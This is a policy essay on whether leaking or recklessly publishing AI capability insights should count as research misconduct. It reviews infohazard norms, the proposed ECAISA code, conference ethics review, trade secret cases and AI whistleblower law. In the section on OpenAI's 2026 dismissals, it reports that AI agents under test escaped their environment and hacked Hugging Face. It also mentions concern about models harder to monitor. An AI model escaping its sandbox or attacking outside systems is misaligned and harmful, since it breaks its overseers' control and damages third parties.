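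This is one person's testimony, without counts of how often any of it happened. The critic could judge only the secrets that people eventually shared, and people may share harmless ones more readily. But the argument about incentives doesn't depend on these anecdotes, because people who gain standing by claiming danger and lose nothing by being wrong will claim it too often.

The critic proposed that people should call something an infohazard only with strong empirical evidence, and only if four things are true:

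- it advances capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference;
- it works on real systems at scale;
- the machine learning community does not already know it reasonably well;
- it has no safety implications and is purely about capabilities.

These conditions reverse the presumption in Conjecture's policy, which made anything that could conceivably advance capabilities secret at first. They would still cover the posted training trick if the researcher had shown that it worked at scale and if it taught nothing about safety. They would exclude the page of code that turns a seemingly harmless model into a competent hacker, because that code is evidence about safety.

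The fourth condition has a drawback. If reinforcement learning from human feedback counts as safety research, the critic's test would have allowed its publication, so anyone who thinks publishing it was a mistake will find the test too lax. Requiring evidence also causes a problem if an investigator has to apply the requirement. A researcher who runs careful experiments before posting a trick would meet the conditions for an infohazard, while one who posts the same trick without testing it would not, despite taking less care.

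### Whether a written rule would avoid these failures

The critic objected to informal norms, and some of the objections are weaker against a written rule that provides a hearing and an appeal. An accuser would have to explain to a panel why an idea was dangerous, and the accused could call experts to show that it was already known or didn't work. A leader could no longer end the discussion by saying that the reasons were secret. At Conjecture, the same person classified secrets and judged leaks, and a written rule could give those roles to different people.

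Hearings about reckless disclosure might also need less secrecy than expected, since the accused has already published the idea, but evidence of harm would be harder to handle. Suppose a company testifies that it had privately tried the same trick and that it worked at scale. That testimony could be decisive, but the company would not want it made public, and the panel might not either, because other developers would learn that the trick was worth copying. If the panel heard the testimony in private and kept it from the accused, she could not answer it, and publishing the panel's reasons would also alert other developers to the trick.

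Appeals wouldn't help with undisclosed ideas. Only researchers who publish can be brought before a panel, so those who withhold worthless ideas as "infohazards" would still get no feedback. The rule might even lead more researchers to do this, because silence would become safe as well as prestigious. A field could try to balance this by penalising exaggerated claims of danger, but it couldn't assess those claims without seeing the withheld ideas.

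The critic was also right that scientific progress usually comes from many people building on one another's work. If only the leading machine learning experts of 2012 had been allowed to see new results, most of the people who have since contributed would never have entered the field. A common remedy is for a small trusted group to review sensitive ideas. The critic expected such a group to be swamped with requests and thought it unlikely to include most of the people who will have the important insights. A formal panel that gave advance clearance would have the same two problems.

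### Outside checking and the fear of accusation

Safety claims are hard to trust unless outsiders can check them. To confirm that a model cannot hack, for example, they need the prompts, the supporting code and some idea of how hard the testers tried. The same information would often help someone else get more capability out of the model. A rule against reckless disclosure would therefore most restrict the details needed to check a safety result.

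A broader definition would also affect some results more than others. A company has reason to make an accusation over a paper that exposes a flaw in its model, but almost nobody has reason to complain about one that makes the model look safe. If researchers expect this, the published record will tilt towards reassuring results even if panels decide every case correctly.

A rough calculation shows how a small risk of investigation might deter a researcher from publishing. The time limits in the federal health rules add up to 300 days, so she might spend that long under suspicion before her university cleared her. Suppose she counts each of those days as a lost day of work and values publishing a particular result at 15 days of work, ignoring its value to everyone else. She is then better off not publishing if she thinks the chance of a full investigation is above 5% (15 ÷ 300), even if she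 is certain to be cleared.

The figures for the value of the paper and the burden of each day are invented, and a researcher with a strong sense of duty would publish anyway. Good procedure and confidentiality could also lower the risk. An officer can dismiss a hopeless complaint in the first few days under a precise rule, but almost any complaint deserves a closer look under a vague one. The Public Health Service once included people still under investigation in an alert system, which Schachman called "terrible", but by 1993 it had decided to list only those found guilty.

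Of the new categories, only a rule against reckless disclosure would make silence the safest choice for researchers, so the argument from openness does not count against the others. A rule on undisclosed ties would give readers more information, and a researcher could comply by adding a sentence that names the funder. A rule against suppressing adverse results would also favour disclosure.

### Vague categories and new ones

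Some of these objections apply to any new category, and others only to a badly drafted one. The table shows which ones apply to an open-ended clause like NSF's and which apply to two rules that a field might draft precisely.

| Objection | Open-ended clause | Precise rule on reckless disclosure | Precise rule on undisclosed ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| People cannot know beforehand what it forbids | Yes | No | No |
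| It could punish unorthodox methods | Yes | Yes, if they make AI more capable | No |
| Other authorities already deal with the act | Often | Mainly where a contract applies | Sometimes |
| It discourages publication of results that others need | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| It blurs what a finding of misconduct means | Yes | Yes | Less |

Better drafting would answer Schachman's complaint about fair notice. The 1995 commission tried something similar for sabotage when it proposed an offence of interference, defined as intentionally taking, hiding or damaging another researcher's equipment, materials, software, writings or products. A scientist who reads that definition knows what to avoid, so Schachman could not have called the offence vague, though he could still have said that sabotage was a matter for universities and the law.

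No wording of the rules can answer the objection that a broader definition would blur what a misconduct finding means. When a university finds that someone fabricated data, other scientists learn that they should distrust the rest of that person's papers. A finding of reckless disclosure would carry no such warning, since the offence is publishing something true, and readers who saw only the word "misconduct" might wrongly discard the researcher's sound work. Hiding a payment is closer to the traditional offences, because it gives readers a reason to re-examine an evaluator's other tests. The blurring is a real drawback but probably a modest one, as the definition already covers both plagiarism and fabrication, and published findings can include the specific offence.

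Schachman noted that the Office of Research Integrity already had about 50 people and a budget of $5 million a year, and argued that dropping the open-ended clause would let officials concentrate on substantial fraud. An AI safety body would probably start with far fewer people and less money, and each extra category would take investigators away from cases of fabricated evaluations, which nearly everyone agrees are misconduct.

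A definition can cover danger without relying entirely on investigators' sense of what is acceptable. The encyclopedia entry *Misconduct in Science* quotes a definition adopted by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. Under that definition, misconduct includes failure to follow "established protocols" when this creates unreasonable risk to people, other vertebrates or the environment. It also includes "dangerous or negligent deviations from accepted practices", a clause open to all of Schachman's objections. The protocol clause is easier to apply because an investigator can compare a researcher's actions with a written procedure. AI safety has no established protocol for publishing capability insights, so the field would have to write one before it could accuse anyone of breaking it.

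## The case for written standards without misconduct findings

A field can write a protocol for publishing dangerous results without treating a breach as misconduct. Researchers would then have clear duties, others would review risky work before publication, and the decisions would be on public record, without anyone having to prove a named person guilty.

Timing is the best argument for this approach. A misconduct investigation begins after publication, when it is too late to withdraw a training trick. A colleague who reads the draft a week earlier can still persuade its author to leave out the code. The threat of punishment might deter the next researcher, but not one who doesn't realize her result is dangerous.

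A standard can also require more than most researchers now do. A federal misconduct finding requires a significant departure from accepted practices, so it can't be used against a fault that nearly all researchers share. Even Schachman accepted that a standard doesn't have to be as precise as the definition of an offence.

General advice of this kind already exists. The UK Research Integrity Office's *Code of Practice for Research* (2025) includes a checklist on which researchers confirm, among other things, that they have declared competing interests and obtained any necessary ethics review for "dual use" work, meaning research that others could use to cause harm. The Office wrote the code as a set of principles for every discipline, from which institutions can draft more detailed rules.

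### A code for AI safety research

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), from Lancaster University, proposes the most detailed set of rules for AI safety, eight principles called the Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment (ECAISA). Navaie starts from the premise that safety research has to show that a system won't do something, even when an attacker is trying to make it, whereas most AI research shows that a system can do something. A system that behaves well in 99.9% of tests may still fail disastrously in the rest.

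ECAISA is meant to let outsiders reconstruct a safety claim, challenge it and see it corrected. Navaie does not offer it as a way to certify that a system is safe, because no finite set of tests can rule such failures out.

Navaie scores a paper on each principle from 0 to 2. A paper gets 2 only if it explicitly shows that its authors met a set threshold, 1 if they went part of the way, and 0 if there is no real evidence that they tried. Doubtful cases get the lower score. Scorers may use only the paper, its appendices and whatever it links to, so a promise that data are "available on request" earns no credit unless the authors explain how to get them. The last column below gives the average for eight well-known papers that Navaie scored, calculated from the averages for each research area.

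| Principle | What researchers should do | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Register hypotheses in advance; release code, data and models unless a documented infohazard exception applies | 0.6 |
| Full reporting | Report failures, null results, funding and conflicts of interest; keep tamper-evident records | 0 |
| Proportionate claims | Claim no more than the measured evidence supports | 1.0 |
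| Independent verification | Have at least one outside team try to break any major safety claim | 0.6 |
| Stewardship | Keep stable, versioned copies of data and models that others can cite and reuse | 0.4 |
| Organised scepticism | Make attacks by a "red team" routine and publish the results | 0.5 |
| Uncertainty | Maintain a register of assumptions, known unknowns and remaining risk | 0 |
| Epistemic hygiene | Separate speculation from fact; explain which decisions a result can support | 1.0 |

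The evaluator who hides a company's payment would breach the principle of full reporting. But a scorer who can read only published material would notice a missing funding statement and not a false one. The evaluator might gain a mark for writing that he had no conflicts of interest. Catching him would require access to contracts or bank records, which the scoring system doesn't provide.

Navaie doesn't expect every paper to meet all eight principles. What researchers owe depends on how others will use the claim:

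- **Exploratory work** needs only clearly labelled conjectures, a simple uncertainty register and a declaration of conflicts of interest.
- **Research claims**, which steer what other researchers study, also need an analysis plan, full reporting of null results and a package that lets others repeat the work.
- **Safety claims**, that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failure, need independent replication or hostile testing, a red-team report and an audit of the uncertainties.
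- **Deployment-critical claims**, which people use to justify releasing a system or making a policy, need all eight principles.

Scaling the burden this way protects people with half-formed ideas from paperwork. But it also gives a company a reason to present a safety claim as ordinary research, because the label determines how much outside checking the claim gets.

### Withholding part of a result

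Full transparency would be reckless for some results, so Navaie offers four levels of disclosure. At the first, researchers publish everything they legally can. At the second, they remove the dangerous details before publishing and record why. At the third, they share sensitive material only with vetted outsiders who agree to terms. At the fourth, they announce that the material exists, explain why they are holding it back, and release it once the risk has fallen.

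These levels help with the conflict between reckless disclosure and suppression. The evaluator who finds that a page of code makes a seemingly harmless model competent at hacking could publish her test results without the code. She could then give the code to a few vetted replicators, so that readers would not have to rely on her word alone. Navaie compares this to the drug industry, where companies publish trial protocols and data on side effects but keep their manufacturing methods secret.

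A researcher who wants to withhold something must make the case to a committee of at least three people: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. A company may replace the outside expert with its own safety team where the knowledge is proprietary, but for safety claims and above it still needs a named external reviewer. Deployment-critical claims require a formal body with standing members and minutes, like the boards that approve experiments on people.

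The committee then fills in and signs a template with five parts:

1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
2. how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do;
3. whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the danger;
4. which level of disclosure applies;
5. a date or condition for looking at the decision again.

An incomplete template is reason enough to refuse the restriction. If the committee approves the restriction, a public log entry records the level of disclosure, the review date, the kinds of material withheld and the members who signed. The paper also names those members. For a deployment-critical claim, the chair also attests that the committee completed all five parts of the template in good faith.

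Anyone can challenge the decision through a public correction channel by arguing that the restriction is too broad or poorly supported, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the review date has passed. A "fresh" committee then reconsiders the case, but only half its members need to have taken no part in the original decision. Navaie sets no deadline for either review and doesn't specify who appoints the second committee.

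This procedure addresses much of the complaint that researchers gain status by claiming infohazards nobody else can examine. Two people besides the lead researcher must see the idea, sign a judgement about it and expect that judgement to be challenged. An outside expert might well recognise the idea as something published years ago. The log is the weak point, because a public entry saying that a laboratory has withheld "training code" for safety reasons would show competitors where to look. Conjecture treated even its interest in a known technique as a secret. Navaie thinks a log can reveal that a restriction exists and the basic reason for it without defeating the restriction, but this is more likely to be true of a vague entry than of an informative one.

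A larger gap is that ECAISA does not cover reckless disclosure, as in the other invented case. Its committee meets only when somebody wants to withhold material, so the researcher who posts her training trick would not need to consult it, and her working code would count in her favour under the transparency principle. ECAISA starts from openness, unlike Conjecture's policy, and sets a standard for when secrecy is justified. To cover reckless disclosure, a field would have to require the same five-part review before certain releases as well, and would need a way to decide which ones.

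### Evidence for the code

Navaie's evidence is more about the state of the field than the effect of the code. In a pilot, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five practices. Nine substantially discussed uncertainty or limitations, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. One met the marker for transparency, and one met the marker for complete reporting. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim.

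Because the pilot covered only ten papers, its 95% intervals are wide, running from 0 to 27.8% for independent verification and from 1.8% to 40.4% for transparency. If one alignment paper in ten were independently verified, a random sample of ten would still include no such paper about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Navaie was also the only coder, so the pilot can't show whether another reader would have reached the same answers. A registered study of at least 30 papers, with two coders, is under way.

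The verification marker is also harsh. Replications usually come out after the paper they test, so a paper could score zero even if three other teams later confirmed its result. Still, the marker does show that none of these authors reported an outside check before publishing, which ECAISA would require for major safety claims. If that is typical, outside checking is not yet an accepted practice, and charging people with misconduct for omitting it would make little sense.

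The scores in the table come from a separate audit of eight influential papers, including OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI, a method of training a model with written principles. Navaie chose the papers for variety rather than at random, and the newest dates from 2023. One author did most of the scoring. A second person independently scored three of the papers on all eight principles, and the two agreed on 83% of the 24 scores. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.79, with a two-point gap penalised four times as heavily as a one-point gap. This suggests that people can apply the rubric consistently, but three papers are too few to establish it.

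Navaie's summary of the audit does not quite match the scores. It puts independent verification near zero in every group, but the average is zero only in red-teaming and between 0.75 and 1 in the other three research areas. The practical conclusion still holds, because a verification score of 1 means careful checking by the authors' own team. The group averages show that at most one of the eight papers can have reached the threshold for outside verification. Uncertainty did score zero in every area. Authors often discuss limitations in prose, as the pilot also found, but none of the eight papers had even part of the structured record Navaie wants.

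None of this shows that ECAISA would make research safer or more reliable. Navaie names no organisation that has adopted it and calls it a proposal, "not a validated intervention". The plan is for a conference, funder or laboratory to eventually apply the code to one group of projects and compare the results with those of a group under existing norms. Until someone runs that trial, the case for the code rests on analogies with aviation, medicine and other fields where mistakes can kill people.

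### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

An earlier attempt at standards dealt more directly with what researchers publish. *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) came from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups. It followed two years of meetings and made six recommendations. It recommended that researchers report what their work contributes, what its consequences might be and how much computing power it used, and that they make it normal to discuss those consequences. It recommended that research leaders review risks early in a project and commend people who identify them. Conferences and journals were to have peer reviewers assess how well authors had thought about consequences, and to set up a separate expert review to decide how to handle papers that look dangerous.

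The Partnership on AI warned venues against judging a paper's danger solely by the risks its author had listed, because authors would then hide the serious ones. It therefore wanted peer reviewers to reward a frank account of the risks, and other experts to consider whether redaction, staged release or restricted access could make the paper safe to publish. A similar argument applies against making reckless disclosure an offence. If an investigator has to prove that a researcher knew of a risk, discussing that risk in her paper creates evidence against her, and her lawyer would advise her to leave it out.

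The recommendations fit the posted training trick better than ECAISA does, since a supervisor who followed them would ask about consequences before she posted anything. But it isn't clear what she should conclude. The Partnership suggested that researchers think harder about the consequences of bigger advances, and a much cheaper training method would be a very big one. It also suggested considering how close the work is to an application. It gave a new gradient descent technique, a basic method for training models, as an example of work so remote from applications that nobody could list its possible consequences, and the training trick is the same kind of work. The Partnership was thinking mainly of surveillance, deepfakes and biased systems, where the harmful use is easier to picture than a general speeding-up of AI.

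Some people did adopt parts of the white paper. Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues, several of whom worked at the Partnership, reported in *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (2022) that the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* had cited it when announcing that it would ask for an ethical statement with papers that involve identifying people or sensitive data about them. The clearest case is Meta's release of OPT-175B, a large language model. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) credited the Partnership's guidelines for the decision to publish the development notes, the daily training logbook and the amount of computing power used. The Partnership on AI's *Recommendations in Practice* presents this as a success.

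In both cases people used the recommendations to disclose more. Meta gave only approved researchers access to the full model, but it did not attribute that restriction to the Partnership, and it released the code and a set of smaller models to everyone. No organisation appears to have said that the white paper led it to withhold a capability insight. Someone who worries about reckless disclosure might think the OPT-175B logbook made things worse, since it was meant to help other researchers build on Meta's work.

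Machine learning conferences have gone further, though not all of them got the idea from the Partnership. NeurIPS required statements of broader impact in 2020, before the white paper came out, and replaced them with a checklist in 2021. *A Culture of Ethical AI* (2022), by CIFAR, Partnership on AI and the Ada Lovelace Institute, reports that some researchers were confused by the 2020 requirement and even hostile to it, because they thought the use of their work was a matter for engineers. In 2021, reviewers flagged about 300 papers for ethical review. NeurIPS conditionally accepted a few of the most serious cases and rejected one paper on ethical grounds.

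NeurIPS was still running ethics review in May 2026, when it called for new reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026). The organisers do not publicly label papers that reviewers flag, and authors decide whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers. This spares authors embarrassment but leaves no public record of the kind Navaie wants. The NeurIPS Code of Ethics covers research ethics and the effects of research on society, while a separate Code of Conduct covers plagiarism and fraud. A large part of the AI research world therefore already separates standards about harm from rules about dishonesty, much as this position recommends.

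### Making compliance a condition

The main objection to this approach is that a standard without a penalty binds only those who choose to follow it. Careful researchers will fill in the template while careless ones post their results without it, so the standard may slow down the people who least need restraining. Navaie accepts a version of this objection. A laboratory that adopts ECAISA alone takes on documentation, hostile testing and committee work that its competitors skip, which puts it at a real disadvantage in competing for money and staff.

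Navaie proposes changing what researchers gain by complying. Conferences could refuse safety papers that lack a replication package or a report of adversarial testing. Funders could reserve 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims, so that no laboratory has to pay to test its competitors' work. Regulators could write similar requirements into codes of practice and government purchasing rules. Poorer research groups would need support, such as free computing time, to do the extra work, or the rules would favour large companies.

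Some journals and funding schemes already impose conditions. TMLR, a machine learning journal, expects authors to discuss harmful effects where relevant, and may in rare cases reject a paper that violates key ethical principles. Srikumar and colleagues describe a Stanford scheme that requires AI researchers applying for funding to identify any risks to society and explain how the project's design will reduce them. The Stanford scheme applies at a better time, because researchers can still change a project before it begins.

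Rejection is a milder sanction than a misconduct finding. It concerns one paper, usually stays private and requires no proof of anyone's state of mind. It also brings back part of the problem the Partnership wanted to avoid, because authors who need a publication will write whatever gets their paper accepted. When NeurIPS made impact statements compulsory in 2020, most researchers in one survey spent less than two hours on theirs, and other studies found that authors preferred to discuss benefits. Srikumar and colleagues suggested that venues might start with voluntary review, partly to remove the incentive to game it.

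A venue can reduce this problem by penalising false answers instead of worrying ones. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for conferences on language technology, comes close to such a rule in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Its checklist covers data, computing costs and potential impacts. Authors who complete it incorrectly or misleadingly can have their papers rejected without review, and since EMNLP 2025 the completed checklist has appeared with each accepted paper. An author therefore has more to fear from concealing a risk than from admitting it. If such a form also asked about funding, the evaluator with a secret client would have to lie in print to keep the client secret.

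Navaie proposes seven safeguards against hollow compliance: random checks of published materials, a lottery that selects claims for outside verification, digital fingerprints of released files, a public channel for corrections, the log of restrictions, minimum contents for red-team reports, and disclosure of any special access the authors had. The first two have flaws. Navaie argues that random checks make faking materials riskier, but the risk depends on what happens to people who are caught, and venues would publish only aggregate results. The lottery is supposed to stop laboratories from understating how important a claim is, yet it draws only from safety claims and deployment-critical claims. A company could keep its claim out of the draw by labeling it ordinary research, so someone would have to check the labels too.

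Faking materials can also count as fabrication under the existing definition of misconduct, so a field that relies on standards would still need investigators for people who lie about meeting them. Other researchers have more reason to meet a condition the more they want what the venue or funder can refuse. A university scientist who needs conference papers to get a job has strong reasons to comply. The researcher with the training trick posts it online herself, so no conference would see it beforehand, and a funder could set terms only if she held one of its grants.

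## The case for leaving leaks to employers and the courts

If the researcher with the training trick worked for an AI company, she could not escape consequences by avoiding conferences and grants. Her employer would probably own the trick, because employment contracts usually assign staff inventions to the company. It could dismiss and sue her, and in some cases prosecutors could charge her with a crime. On this view, a professional offence adds little, because the existing penalties are heavier than any a safety organisation could impose and courts can compel people to produce evidence.

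The case for leaving leaks to employers and the courts is most convincing when an employee steals something valuable. It is weaker for other leaks, because the remedies that employers and courts offer protect whoever owns the information, and the people the information might harm are usually not its owners.

### What contracts and trade secret law require

A confidentiality agreement is a contract in which someone promises to keep certain information private. To win a claim, a company must show that the person accepted the agreement in return for something (usually a job), that the agreement covered the information, and that the person disclosed it without permission. It doesn't matter whether the information was dangerous. Most agreements exclude facts that are already public, and many continue after the person leaves. But they bind only the people who sign them, so a journalist who hears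 a secret from an employee hasn't breached one.

Most American employees work "at will", which means a company can generally dismiss someone it suspects of leaking without proving the leak or giving a reason, as long as the dismissal doesn't break a specific law, such as a ban on retaliation.

Trade secret law can reach people who never signed anything, but the owner has more to prove. Under US federal law, information is a trade secret only if:

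- its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret; and
- it has economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means.

The owner must also show misappropriation. This usually means someone obtained the secret by theft or deceit, or passed it on when they knew, or had reason to know, that they had a duty to keep it confidential. A rival who works out the same method independently has not misappropriated it. A court can order people to stop using the secret and award the owner its losses and the other side's gains. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can also award up to twice that sum in additional damages.

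To convict someone of stealing a trade secret, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. Recklessness, the state of mind that most worries people in AI safety, is therefore not enough for a conviction. An employee who posts her company's method because she doesn't care who uses it might lose a civil suit without having committed this crime.

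None of these proceedings requires a judge to decide whether a method makes the world less safe. The table compares existing remedies with a rule against reckless disclosure.

| What happens | Can an owner act? | Could a reckless disclosure rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| An employee leaks a dangerous training method | Yes | Yes |
| An employee leaks a harmless product plan | Yes | No |
| A company publishes its own dangerous method | No, the company is the owner | Yes, if the rule covers companies or the staff who decide |
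| An independent researcher posts her own dangerous method | No, she is the owner | Yes |

Suing works better against private leaks than public ones. If an employee has taken a method to one competitor, a court can order that competitor to stop using it. Once the method is on a public website and widely known, it is no longer a secret, and the owner can only sue the leaker for money. The leaker probably can't pay what the method was worth.

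The owners of leaked secrets have a strong motive to act, and they have access logs, lawyers and money, while a professional body would depend on volunteers or a small staff. But an owner's motive depends on the secret's commercial value, so a company may spend heavily to protect a chip design and ignore a dangerous leak that costs it nothing.

### The Google engineer

In Linwei Ding's case, the courts dealt with a leak as this position expects them to. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he began taking confidential files in 2022, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. The files described the hardware and software Google uses to train large AI models. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), the charges covered 105 documents that prosecutors called trade secrets,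 and the jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts.

In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven counts of economic espionage, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Those counts required proof that the defendant intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit, and Chhabria found too little evidence of that. He upheld the seven counts of trade secret theft, each of which carries up to ten years in prison.

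Ding's sentence was far below the maximum. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that he received one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. He is appealing. The State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

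A rule against reckless disclosure would almost certainly have changed nothing. The safety field's disapproval wouldn't have deterred a man who risked prison to build a business, and he didn't need its grants or conferences. A misconduct panel would also have had a harder job than the jury. It would have had to decide whether he knew that wider access to Google's designs could cause serious harm, while prosecutors only had to show that the designs were Google's secrets and that he stole them. The case does show that courts can be slow, though, since about two and a half years passed between his indictment in March 2024 and his sentence.

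### OpenAI's 2024 dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

Most leaks never reach a court. In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers. One, Leopold Aschenbrenner, worked on a team dedicated to keeping AI safe.

Aschenbrenner later described the supposed leak as a brainstorming document about the preparedness, safety and security measures needed on the path to AGI. In remarks quoted by NDTV, he said he had sent it to three outside researchers for feedback. He told an interviewer that this was "totally normal at OpenAI at the time", according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. Thezvi's *OpenAI #8* adds that he removed sensitive material first. When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning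 for AGI in 2027 or 2028.

He also believed that the document was only part of the reason. Months earlier he had shared a memo about weak security with OpenAI's board, and the company had given him an official warning. By his account, OpenAI told him that the memo was why it was firing him this time instead of warning him again. OpenAI has said that the security concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. It has not published the document, so outsiders can't check either side's description of it.

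If Aschenbrenner's description is right, a panel applying a reckless disclosure rule would have cleared him. A planning date might interest competitors, but it is not a method or result that would help them build more capable AI. OpenAI could have dismissed him anyway, because an employer doesn't need to show that a disclosure was dangerous. A published acquittal might have helped his reputation, but he did well without one. Two months after losing his job, he published a long essay on AI that went viral, and he used its ideas to start a hedge fund, which Fortune (2025) put at $1.5 billion. Dismissal was not a severe penalty for him, though it can be for a researcher with few other options.

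### OpenAI's 2026 dismissal of three safety staff

On 1 October 2026 news broke that OpenAI had dismissed the researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni and the programme manager Jasmine Wang. In July, AI agents OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked the evaluator METR to audit the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

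OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported Korbak's statement that OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. The stated reason for Wang's dismissal was that she had read an executive's email, which OpenAI accused her of doing. She replied that the company had given her access for recruiting and had failed to remove it when she asked.

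On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a joint letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They said that they had acted within OpenAI's norms, and that the company was still developing its policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. They also denied being the source of an article in *The Information* about a secret technique behind Astra, a new OpenAI model. According to KSL's *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy*, OpenAI replied that it never dismisses people for raising concerns and that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but it gave no details.

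The public evidence doesn't show who is right. One side's "established procedures" are hard to reconcile with the other's account of policies written "in real time", but they may be describing different rules. A formal misconduct process would have given the three a written charge, the evidence against them and a chance to respond. That would have been a real improvement, but it probably wouldn't have saved their jobs, since OpenAI could have dismissed them before any hearing. Nothing made public suggests that they released an insight that would help others build more capable AI.

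The Astra article is closer to the kind of leak a reckless disclosure rule would cover. A secret technique might be useful to competitors, but the article also raised concerns that newer models may be harder to monitor, which the public and regulators have good reason to want to know about. The three said the article had undermined their efforts to agree limits on unmonitorable designs across companies. Nobody has publicly identified the source. If someone did, a panel would have to decide whether the source was a reckless leaker or a whistleblower.

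Nolan (2026) argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Leaving leaks to employers preserves that arrangement, because the company that a disclosure embarrasses also decides whether it was a leak.

### How companies review what they publish

Companies can prevent some harmful disclosures by reviewing research before its release. Anthropic has said that it considers no area of research automatically safe to publish. It weighs each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and sends difficult cases to a formal infohazard review. It does not appear to have published enough about that review for an outsider to tell who decides, how long a decision takes or whether a researcher can appeal. Conjecture's policy, which names a coordinator and includes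 a threat of dismissal, remains easier to examine.

Less is publicly known about how OpenAI decides. The 2026 letter gives some information about OpenAI's rules for sharing work with outsiders. Balesni said he had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. All three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations, which suggests they thought the existing rules were unclear. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had complained in an interview with Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff influenced what it published.

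His complaint points to a general difficulty, which is that outsiders cannot tell from a company's silence whether it is keeping a method secret because the method is dangerous, because it is profitable, or because a paper about it would attract criticism. An employee who ignores the review breaks a company rule whatever the reason for the decision, so a company's punishment for an unauthorised disclosure is poor evidence that the disclosure was harmful. A professional body that simply adopted companies' decisions would end up enforcing their commercial interests.

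### What the law protects

Any offence of leaking could be used against an employee who reveals that an AI system is dangerous. Federal trade secret law makes an exception for someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The exception does not cover telling a newspaper, and many dangers from AI are not illegal.

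California's general whistleblower law also protects only reports about violations. In September 2025 the state partly closed this gap with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee is now protected when reporting a breach of the Act, such as a large developer's false statement about catastrophic risk. Staff responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents are also protected when they report a danger that breaks no law.

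That danger must be specific and substantial and result from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists.

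An employee can report such a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators, so the Act would probably not protect an employee who described the danger only to METR. The attorney general's office is willing to sue AI companies, and its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of endangering the public through the Hugging Face attack. However, LawAI warned that the California attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene in a danger when no law has been broken.

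SB 53 also requires employers to give staff written notice of their rights every year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report and brief directors every quarter. Developers also cannot use agreements to stop covered staff from reporting to the authorities, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

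The gaps matter because people outside the companies do much of the safety testing. Changes to the bill removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Outside evaluators have no protection either. LawAI also thinks the fine for retaliation, up to $10,000 per violation, is too small to deter a large developer. A developer counts as large at $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for one violation is 0.002% of that. An employee's lawsuit for damages may be a bigger threat.

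### What company policies promise

Company policies can protect more people than the law does, but outsiders can't always read them. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, compared seven developers. It found that OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had published parts of theirs. It found no published policy from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI.

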